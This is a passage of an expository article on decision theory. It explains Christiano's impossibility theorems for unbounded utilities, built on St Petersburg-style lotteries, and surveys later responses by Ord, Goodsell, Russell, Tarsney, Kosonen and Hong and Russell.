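| X4 | 8/81 | 8/81 | 32/243 |
| X8 | 16/243 | 16/243 | 64/729 |

But X2∞ looks better than X∞. Every prize above the baseline is 4/3 as likely as before, and the baseline is only a third as likely. In fact,

X∞ = 1/4 X0 + 3/4 X2∞

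so playing X∞ amounts to taking a 3/4 chance of playing X2∞ and getting X0 otherwise. If X2∞ is better than X0, intermediate mixtures makes X2∞ strictly better than X∞. That contradicts X∞ ≥ X2∞.

Christiano says that X∞ needs to be "more infinite" than the usual St Petersburg lottery. This is because exchanging a coin flip for a sure outcome moves a prize one step down the sequence and doubles its probability. In the usual lottery each prize is half as likely as the one before, so the doubling just restores the original lottery. When each prize is 2/3 as likely as the one before, the doubling gives 4/3 of the old probability. Any ratio above 1/2 produces such a gain, but above about 0.707 there isn't enough X0 to pair with all the later prizes.

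The conflict also appears if we try to give the two lotteries finite values. Let the utilities be 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that each coin flip is worth as much as the outcome that replaces it. Changing X∞ into X2∞ then loses only the 2/9 chance of X1, so X∞ should be worth 2/9 more than X2∞. It should also be worth 3/4 as much as X2∞. The only finite values that satisfy both conditions are −2/3 for X∞ and −8/9 for X2∞, but neither lottery has a prize worth less than 0.

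### Showing that X2∞ is better than X0

X2∞ seems obviously better than X0, since it gives a good chance of X1 and its other prizes seem better still. The proof is short if the agent can compare all outcomes. If X2 were no better than X0, a coin flip between them would be no better than X0 either. But that coin flip is at least as good as X1, which is better than X0. So X2 must be better than X0, and by the same argument so must X4, X8 and the rest. Replacing every prize in X2∞ except X1 with X0 therefore gives a gamble between X0 and X1 that is no better than X2∞. By intermediate mixtures, this gamble is better than X0, so X2∞ is too.

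Without comparability, one can't assume that X8, for example, is better than X0, because the conditions only compare gambles involving X8 with other things. The following argument avoids that assumption. Let n be 2, 4, 8 or any later power of two. A coin flip between X0 and X2 is at least as good as X1, and a coin flip between X0 and X4 is at least as good as X2. Substituting the second into the first shows that a 1/4 chance of X4, with X0 otherwise, is at least as good as X1. Continuing in this way,

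(1 − 1/n) X0 + 1/n Xn ≥ X1 > X0

So a gamble G that gives a small enough chance of Xn, and X0 otherwise, is at least as good as X0 for sure. Replacing the X0 inside G with another copy of G gives Xn a higher probability, and by weak dominance the new gamble is at least as good as G. Repeating this step brings the probability of Xn as close to 1 as you like, and mixing in more X0 gives every probability in between. Any gamble between X0 and Xn that leaves some chance of X0 is therefore at least as good as X0.

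X2∞ has a 1/9 chance of X0, which can be divided into infinitely many smaller pieces, one for each of X2, X4, X8 and so on. Each prize together with its piece of X0 forms a gamble that is at least as good as X0. Replacing all these gambles with X0 leaves X1 untouched, so

X2∞ ≥ 8/27 X1 + 19/27 X0 > X0

where the last step is intermediate mixtures again. This completes the proof.

Christiano finishes with different arithmetic, using intermediate mixtures only for probabilities of 3/4 and 8/9. He thinks a version with other numbers could probably use 1/2 alone. His proof therefore doesn't apply intermediate mixtures to very small probabilities, which some readers may distrust, though such probabilities still enter through the infinite mixtures in the dominance condition. He is also fairly sure that the theorem doesn't need transitivity, because he uses transitivity only for short manipulations.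 The same proof with good and bad exchanged rules out preferences with no limit to how bad outcomes can get.

### Does the regrouping assume continuity?

One commenter asked whether rewriting an infinite mixture in another form relies on a hidden continuity axiom. The probabilities in the new form add up to 1, but the post otherwise avoids infinite sums, so the commenter didn't see what justified the step.

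The commenter then answered that both expressions represent the same probability distribution. For example, 1/2 A + 1/4 A + 1/8 A + … is another way of writing A. One can check the regrouping in the proof by adding up the probability of each outcome. X0 has 1/9 on its own and 4/27 + 8/81 + 16/243 + … = 4/9 inside the brackets, for a total of 5/9, as required.

The substantive assumption about infinity comes after the rewriting, when dominance lets the agent replace infinitely many parts of a lottery at once. The rewriting requires no assumption about preferences.

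### What each condition does

The table shows why three of the four conditions matter. Each row describes a familiar kind of preference that breaks one condition and satisfies the other three.

| Preferences | Condition they break |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility, with utilities between fixed limits | Unbounded utilities |
| Maximise expected utility, with no upper limit but a lower one, and treat all infinite expectations as equal | Intermediate mixtures |
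| Fishburn's example, in which some infinite lotteries have less utility than their worst prize | Weak lottery-lottery dominance |

In the second row, a 50% or even one-in-a-million chance of a St Petersburg lottery is exactly as good as getting the lottery for certain. Christiano expected some people to find intermediate mixtures more controversial than weak dominance, because many theories hold that the probability of getting something infinitely good makes no difference. He finds that unappealing enough to reject those theories out of hand, but leaves the choice to readers.

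Russell cites a 2008 result by Terrence Fine to show that preferences with unbounded real utilities can satisfy independence for all lotteries, and observes that none of these preferences satisfy Blackwell and Girshick's condition. They satisfy transitivity and intermediate mixtures, so by Christiano's theorem they must violate even the weak form of dominance.

Russell also describes the preferences still open to someone who keeps Blackwell and Girshick's condition and can compare all lotteries. These preferences can always be represented by lists of bounded numbers, possibly infinitely long, which are compared like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only if the first is tied, and so on. Christiano's theorem, like Blackwell and Girshick's condition, rules out an endless sequence of outcomes each infinitely better than the last, because a coin flip for something infinitely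 better beats the present outcome. His proof doesn't assume that the agent can compare all lotteries.

In a comment, Christiano gave a more intuitive version of the proof under slightly different assumptions. Suppose you play a St Petersburg lottery, see the result, and may then exchange your prize for a half chance of playing a second one. If you won 16, you should accept, because even if the second lottery stopped after 34 flips, it would be worth 34, and a half chance of it would be worth 17. The same reasoning applies to any other prize if the stopping point is late enough. By dominance, a half chance of a St Petersburg lottery is then at least as good as a whole one, which contradicts the intermediate mixtures assumption.

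A reader found it hard to see why the result of one lottery should affect what you think of another. The second lottery is worth as much as before, but the result turns your first ticket from something better than any of its prizes into a single prize. Another commenter noted that this makes the agent exploitable, because someone could charge it an arbitrarily large finite amount for each exchange. This would be hard to do in practice, since someone has to be able to offer a lottery with unlimited prizes.

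### The second theorem

The argument so far doesn't apply to an agent who rejects the intermediate mixtures condition. Christiano's other theorem doesn't use that condition. It shows that, for agents for whom outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, transitivity is inconsistent with the following two conditions.

The condition "symmetric unbounded utilities" requires that some outcome X1 is better than some outcome X0, and that any gain can be offset by a large enough loss, and any loss by a large enough gain. More exactly, for any outcome X and any outcome better than X, there is an outcome worse than X, and at least twice as far from it, such that a 2/3 chance of the better one and a 1/3 chance of the worse one is no better than X. Likewise, for any outcome worse than X, there is one better than X such that a 2/3 chance of the worse one and a 1/3 chance of the better one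 is at least as good as X.

Under weak outcome-lottery dominance, if every lottery in a sequence is at least as good as a fixed outcome, then so is any mixture of them, and the same holds for "at most as good". It is the special case of weak lottery-lottery dominance in which all the lotteries in one of the sequences are the same sure outcome.

Starting from X0 and X1, one can build a sequence by offsetting each outcome with one on the other side, measuring alternately from X0 and from X1. Christiano calls the outcomes X1, X−2, X7, X−14, X31 and so on, after utilities that would make each offset exact. X−2 is twice as far below 0 as X1 is above it. X7 is 6 above 1, which is twice as far as X−2 is below 1. X−14 is again twice as far below 0 as X7 is above it. The lottery gives these outcomes probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on:

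X±∞ = 1/2 X1 + 1/4 X−2 + 1/8 X7 + 1/16 X−14 + 1/32 X31 + …

Pair the prizes from the start:

X±∞ = 3/4 (2/3 X1 + 1/3 X−2) + 3/16 (2/3 X7 + 1/3 X−14) + …

With the utilities above, the first pair is worth 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 and the second is worth 14/3 − 14/3 = 0. Every pair is at most as good as X0, so by dominance X±∞ is at most as good as X0.

Now leave the first prize alone and pair the rest:

X±∞ = 1/2 X1 + 3/8 (2/3 X−2 + 1/3 X7) + 3/32 (2/3 X−14 + 1/3 X31) + …

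The first bracket is worth −4/3 + 7/3 = 1, and the second is worth −28/3 + 31/3 = 1. Every part is at least as good as X1, so X±∞ is at least as good as X1. By transitivity, X0 is at least as good as X1, which contradicts the assumption that X1 is better than X0.

Adding up the expected utility one prize at a time shows where the two answers come from.

| Prize | Probability | Probability × utility | Running total |
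|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X−2 | 1/4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| X7 | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| X−14 | 1/16 | −0.875 | 0 |
| X31 | 1/32 | 0.969 | 0.969 |

The total returns to 0 after every bad prize and gets closer to 1 after every good one, so it does not converge. The swings never exceed 1, whereas in the first post's example they grew without limit, but they still lead to a contradiction.

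### Why the second theorem is harder to escape

The first post's theorem about good and bad outcomes compared the lottery with X0 under both pairings. If "worse" and "better" were weakened to "at most as good" and "at least as good", an agent could accept both conclusions by treating the lottery as exactly as good as X0. The new proof prevents this by using two reference outcomes, X0 and X1, with a gap between them. A footnote in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* had already suggested such a gap. The suggestion was that if every lottery in a sequence is better than one outcome, a mixture of them should at least be better than some outcome worse than that one.

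Treating infinities as equal doesn't help either. When the only unlimited prizes are good ones, an agent can give every St Petersburg lottery the value "infinity" and treat them as tied. But in X±∞ the good prizes contribute infinity and the bad ones contribute minus infinity, so the sum is undefined. Christiano made a related point in the comments. If a 2% chance of something infinitely bad can balance a 1% chance of something infinitely good, then the size of the probabilities matters, contrary to the view that a 1% chance of something infinitely good is just as good as having it for sure.

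The same difference appears in Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure Thing Principle, which has a weak part about options that are at least as good and a strict part about options that are better. An agent who regards all St Petersburg tickets as equally good, even after paying $50 for one, violates only the strict part. If there are unlimited positive and negative prizes, an agent who ranks all lotteries has to violate the weak part too. Suppose you will learn which pair the prize of X±∞ belongs to. Whatever you learn, the lottery will then be at most as good as X0 under the first pairing and at least as good as X1 under the second.

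An agent that treats X±∞ as incomparable with X0 and X1 violates weak outcome-lottery dominance, because that condition requires the agent to make both comparisons. One could weaken the condition again, requiring only that a mixture of lotteries, each at least as good as X, is not worse than X. Incomparability would satisfy this version, but the agent would then have no view on whether to accept a gamble in place of X1 even when every part of the gamble is at least as good as X1.

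As in the first post, the result does not cover utilities that are unbounded in only one direction. Christiano thinks that almost anyone who accepts unbounded utilities should accept them in both directions, and should therefore either give up weak outcome-lottery dominance or stop having preferences over all lotteries. He also grants that his symmetry condition is stronger than the proof needs, since it covers every pair of outcomes and the proof uses only one alternating sequence. For example, an agent with a supreme outcome that no loss could offset would violate the condition, but the same contradiction would follow if its other outcomes still formed the sequence X1, X−2, X7, X−14, ….

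## Objections to the better result and later work, 2022 to 2026

In Christiano's informal version of his proof, an agent with unbounded utilities would pay to swap any prize from a St Petersburg lottery for a 50% chance of a fresh one. MichaelStJules (2022), in *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, asks whether the problem is the agent's preferences or its habit of acting on them one step at a time. He compares the agent with Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert and gets a lift only if the driver predicts that he will pay on reaching town. The hitchhiker does best by committing to pay, even though paying will look pointless once he is safe. Similarly, an agent with unbounded utilities could commit to keeping the best St Petersburg lottery on offer, whatever prize it draws, and then nobody could charge it for swaps. MichaelStJules still prefers bounded utilities, because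 commitments are messy and risky and he isn't sure that they help beyond this case. Commitments also don't affect Christiano's theorems, which concern the agent's preferences before it has drawn anything.

### Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned how much the better result could show. He liked that Christiano hadn't assumed that gambles have real-number values. But he argued that many theories have outlandish implications for the St Petersburg lottery, so an outlandish implication there is weak evidence against any one of them. He saw the same pattern in population ethics, where every theory has strange consequences once the number of people varies or is infinite.

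Ord would give little credit even to a theory that provably avoided trouble in St Petersburg cases. Decision theorists developed their rules for finite or well-behaved cases, and he expects some of them to need adjusting in other cases. For example, he is sympathetic to the sure-thing principle, but it implies that a St Petersburg lottery is better than itself. He guesses that the principle shouldn't apply to gambles worth more than any of their possible outcomes.

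It is unclear whether this restriction exempts X±∞, Christiano's lottery of alternating good and bad prizes. Some of those prizes are far better than anything the lottery could plausibly be worth. If the restriction concerns final prizes, it doesn't exempt X±∞, and the contradiction remains. To avoid it, Ord would have to extend the restriction to gambles whose parts are themselves gambles.

Christiano replied that his theorems establish an inconsistency, which he considered worse than a strange result. Someone who gives up weak outcome-lottery dominance accepts that a mixture of gambles can fail to be at least as good as an outcome even when every gamble in the mixture is strictly better than that outcome. That person can still assign numbers to outcomes and call them utilities, but Christiano would no longer call the procedure expected utility maximisation. He concluded that no preferences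 over all lotteries have an unbounded utility function, though he allowed that he might be wrong about which features define expected utility maximisation. He added that St Petersburg cases already dominate ordinary utilitarian estimates, and that he had turned against unbounded utilities after failing to get coherent answers about the value of faster technological progress or the harm of an AI takeover.

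Another commenter thought the more important lesson was that transitivity and the countable sure-thing principle together exclude St Petersburg lotteries, and recommended Russell and Isaacs's paper. Christiano hadn't seen it and said it seemed better than his post.

The disagreement with Ord is partly about what to call an agent who rejects dominance for infinite mixtures, but more substantially about how much of decision theory such an agent can keep.

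### Keeping everything except countable dominance

Goodsell (2023) argues in *Unbounded Utility* that the agent can keep a great deal. He starts with a puzzle from Barry Nalebuff that resembles Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's example of the side coin. Someone tosses a coin repeatedly. An "early" ticket pays 2^n if the first tails comes on toss n. A "late" ticket ignores the opening toss and counts from the next one. Each payoff has the same probability on both tickets, so they seem equally good. But suppose you learn only that the first tails after the opening toss came n tosses later. The late ticket then pays 2^n, while the early ticket pays either 2 or 2^(n+1) with equal probability, an expected payoff of 2^n + 1. The early ticket is better by 1 for every n, so by the countable sure-thing principle it is better before you learn anything.

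One could reply that infinite gambles with the same odds needn't be equally good. Goodsell blocks this reply with a third ticket, which depends on a separate coin. If you learn how many tosses the slower of the two coins took to land tails, but not which coin was slower, the third ticket and the early ticket each have only finitely many possible prizes, with the same odds, so they are equally good. This is true whatever number you learn, so by the countable sure-thing principle they are equally good beforehand. By the same argument, the third ticket is as good as the late one, even though the early ticket is better than the late one. Anyone who rejects Christiano's theorems by denying that only final probabilities matter therefore still has to address the countable sure-thing principle.

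Goodsell leaves open whether to give up that principle or unbounded utilities. He proves that an agent with unbounded utilities can consistently keep completeness, transitivity, the ordinary sure-thing principle and stochastic dominance. Under stochastic dominance, A is at least as good as B if, for every outcome, A is at least as likely as B to do better than that outcome. If A is also more likely to do so for some outcome, A is strictly better. The chapter with this proof appeared in the journal *Noûs* as *Decision theory unbound* (2024).

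The proof uses an order that a commenter under Christiano's first post also recommended. A lottery's capped expectation at t is its expected utility after replacing every utility above t with t and every utility below −t with −t. Lottery A is at least as good as lottery B if A's capped expectation is at least as high as B's for every t beyond some point. Capped expectations are always finite, and for lotteries with finite support the order agrees with expected utility.

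Christiano's proof uses two lotteries, X∞ and X2∞. Suppose their outcomes have utilities 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At a cap of 2^n, X∞ scores (4/3)^(n+1) − 2/3 and X2∞ scores 4/3 times as much. This order therefore ranks X2∞ above X∞, but weak lottery-lottery dominance requires X∞ to be at least as good as X2∞.

Christiano turned X∞ into X2∞ by replacing X1 with X0, then replacing coin flips with sure prizes of the same expected utility. Each flip also has the same score as the prize that replaces it, provided the cap is not below the flip's larger prize. But at a cap of 8, a coin flip between X0 and X16 scores 4, while the X8 that replaces it scores 8. Replacing each flip for a larger prize also raises the score, and together these gains exceed the loss from replacing X1 with X0.

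| Cap | Score of X∞ | Score of X2∞ | Loss from replacing X1 | Gain from flips beyond the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 2.49 | 3.33 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| 1,024 | 23.01 | 30.68 | 0.22 | 7.89 |

Raising the cap to 16 makes the flip between X0 and X16 equal to X8 again, but infinitely many flips still lie beyond the new cap. Each time the cap doubles, the flips beyond it become two thirds as probable and the gain on each one doubles, so the total gain rises by a third. Any single replacement stops making a difference once the cap is high enough, but all the replacements together make a difference at every cap.

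This conflict doesn't depend on caps. X2∞ is 4/3 times as likely as X∞ to reach any given prize above the baseline, so it stochastically dominates X∞. Any theory that respects stochastic dominance and allows unbounded utilities must therefore violate weak lottery-lottery dominance.

At high caps, the capped score of X±∞, whose utilities are 1, −2, 7, −14 and so on, keeps moving back and forth between about 1/3 and 2/3. The order therefore ranks X±∞ above X0 and below X1. Yet X±∞ is a mixture of gambles that are each exactly as good as X0 and, regrouped, a mixture of gambles that are each exactly as good as X1. If the lower cap is −2t instead of −t, every good prize cancels the bad prize paired with it, and X±∞ becomes exactly as good as X0. Goodsell's conditions give no reason to prefer one pair of caps over the other.

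Goodsell uses the capped order to prove consistency, but doesn't present it as the correct theory. He points out that variations on the construction give different answers to questions whose answers seem obvious. His conditions don't require an agent to rank all infinite gambles with finite expected utilities by those expectations. This gives some support to Christiano's view that countable dominance is part of what makes a theory an expected utility theory. Without it, an agent needs another principle to justify using expected utility for infinite gambles, even harmless ones.

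Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023) identifies another problem, a conflict between stochastic dominance and a principle called Negative Reflection. The principle says that if X would not be better than Y whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, then X is not better than Y now. Let A and B be independent St Petersburg tickets, with every prize on B reduced by 1. Whatever prize A yields, that prize is not better than the unplayed B. Negative Reflection therefore implies that A is not better than B before either is played, although A stochastically dominates B. Treating a finite prize and an unplayed ticket as incomparable doesn't help, because the principle only requires that the prize is not better.

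### Stochastic dominance as a complete theory

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) explores a theory whose only requirement is that an agent reject any option that another option stochastically dominates. This looks far too weak, because it lets an agent turn down an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1. That gamble doesn't stochastically dominate doing nothing, since doing nothing rules out the loss.

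Tarsney answers by including the value that the agent cannot affect. Someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much there is already. For any level of total value, the gamble raises the world to that level if the coin lands well and the world would otherwise have fallen short by up to 3. It takes the world below that level if the coin lands badly and the world would otherwise have exceeded it by less than 1. With enough uncertainty about the background value, it is roughly three times as likely to fall in the first range as in the second, so the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing.

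Gambles on tiny probabilities benefit much less. A gamble that has probability p of an enormous gain and otherwise changes nothing can raise the chance of reaching any given level by at most p, while a modest sure gain may raise it by more. Tarsney's criterion can therefore require an agent to accept many ordinary good bets but allow it to decline a St Petersburg game or a stranger's promise of astronomical rewards.

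The preferences that this criterion requires satisfy transitivity, intermediate mixtures and weak lottery-lottery dominance, however uncertain the background is. By Christiano's theorem, they can't also satisfy his unbounded utilities condition. At some point in the sequence X1, X2, X4, …, a coin flip for the next outcome stops dominating the current one, because the stakes are too large relative to the background uncertainty. The agent may still take every flip, but if its preferences then satisfy the unbounded utilities condition, they must violate one of the other three conditions.

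### Which gambles a theory has to cover

Garrabrant had proposed leaving out lotteries whose expected utility diverges. *Utility need not be bounded*, a LessWrong post by Richard Kennaway, takes a similar approach to Savage's axioms. Kennaway's revised axioms allow every preference that Savage's allow, along with some that have unbounded utilities. He compares this to integration, where mathematicians start with functions whose integrals are obvious, extend the definition as far as they can by taking limits, and accept that some functions have no integral. His axioms similarly cover well-behaved infinite games but exclude, for example, a St Petersburg lottery in which every other prize is negative.

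A reader compared excluding these games to avoiding Arrow's impossibility theorem for voting systems by excluding the cases that cause trouble. Some people, including this reader, give the excluded games a positive probability and have preferences about them. Kennaway answered that Savage's axioms exclude even more, since bounding utility removes every St Petersburg lottery. He thought nobody could have preferences about everything without violating some reasonable-sounding condition.

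A commenter called tailcalled objected to MichaelStJules that Savage's axioms require preferences over every mathematically possible assignment of outcomes to states, including physically impossible ones. MichaelStJules granted that this might be stronger than necessary. But he thought it unreasonable to rule out every version of Christiano's lotteries, because people can be wrong about physics, so "physically impossible" usually means very improbable. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) also needs a rich set of possibilities. Its theorem applies only if one divides up outcomes so that any scenario involving them could in principle arise.

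### What bounded utilities cost

Christiano considers bounded utilities the easiest way to avoid the impossibility. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that when the goodness of a world is the sum of everyone's well-being, bounded utilities can favour options that are better for no one and worse for some.

Suppose a million people can each have 4 units of well-being for sure, or each have 10 if a single coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A planner gives a total of T units the utility T/(T + 1,000,000), which never reaches 1. The sure option has a utility of 0.8 and the coin flip an expected utility of about 0.45, so the planner chooses the sure option. But each person would get 5 units on average from the coin flip. If they are neutral about risks to their own well-being, the planner has chosen the worse option for every one of them. Kosonen also considers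 people who are averse to such risks.

Bounded utilities may not stop an agent from letting tiny probabilities dominate its decisions. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that philosophers usually test for this with a choice between a sure good and a tiny chance of something enormous, but real choices are seldom like that. A voter's candidate already has a fair chance of winning, and one vote changes that chance slightly. Efforts to prevent human extinction likewise make a slight change to humanity's already fair chance of survival.

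Suppose the world will have a value of either a billion or minus a billion, and an agent's utility for a value x is x/(1 + |x|), which stays between −1 and 1. Adding 1 to the world's value in either case raises expected utility by only about 10^−18, because both utilities are already so close to the bounds. Moving a probability of 10^−17 from the bad world to the good one raises it by about 2 × 10^−17, so the agent prefers this shift to the sure gain of 1. An agent who maximised expected value would take the sure gain, since the shift raises expected value by only 0.00000002.

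Tarsney proves that no preferences can avoid such choices in general while satisfying three conditions: they contain no cycles, they respect a minimal dominance principle, and any outcome could be better or worse. He recommends allowing people to have incomplete preferences, which neither always favour tiny chances of vast goods nor always reject them. His argument is also a problem for anyone who wants a threshold probability below which to ignore a possibility, as MattAlexander (2025) asks readers to propose in *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*. The voting case involves a small difference between two probabilities, but no small probability.

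### Gambles that affect many people

Kosonen's objection relies on the Pareto principle that an option at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that this principle has problems in a world with infinitely many people.

They divide the guests of an infinite hotel into a red team and a blue team. Each team has cohorts of 2, 16, 512 and, in general, 2^(n²) people. In the first game, one coin flip picks a team, and a second coin is flipped until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, everyone in cohort n of the chosen team gets a cake. In the second game, if the first heads comes on flip n + 1, everyone in cohort n of both teams gets a cake. Each member of cohort n has a 1/2^(n+1) chance of a cake in either game, so the two games are equally good for everyone. Yet whichever flip first lands heads,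 the first game gives out more cakes.

| First heads | Cakes if one team wins | Cakes if both teams can win |
|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Flip 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Flip 3 | 512 | 32 |
| Flip 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

The Pareto principle implies that the games are equally good overall. But statewise dominance implies that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better, so if more cake is always better, the game with one winning team is better. Nobody can get more than one cake, so limiting how good a single life can be doesn't remove the conflict. A planner with a bounded utility for the total number of cakes would accept statewise dominance and reject the Pareto principle.

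Hong and Russell generalise the example using two weak conditions about trade-offs. One is that a large enough benefit to other people can make up for any finite group's loss. The other is that, for each person, some good at a given probability is at least as good as any particular good at the same or a lower probability. Many theories that are risk-averse or discount small probabilities satisfy both. Hong and Russell find every way out of the paradox quite radical.

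This kind of conflict also arises with finite populations. In an argument from Goodsell's dissertation, the number of people is finite but follows a St Petersburg lottery, and stochastic dominance conflicts with two assumptions. One is that it doesn't matter who has which life. The other is that two options are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing, and the same prospects if they exist, under both. Russell proves a similar conflict between stochastic dominance, the requirement that gains far away can make up for losses nearby, and the idea that options can be compared without considering people they don't affect. Assumptions like these are among the usual arguments for total utilitarianism, which is itself one of the main reasons to accept unbounded utilities. A utilitarian who gives up countable dominance and adopts Goodsell's theory, which keeps stochastic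 dominance, will therefore have to give up some of those arguments too.
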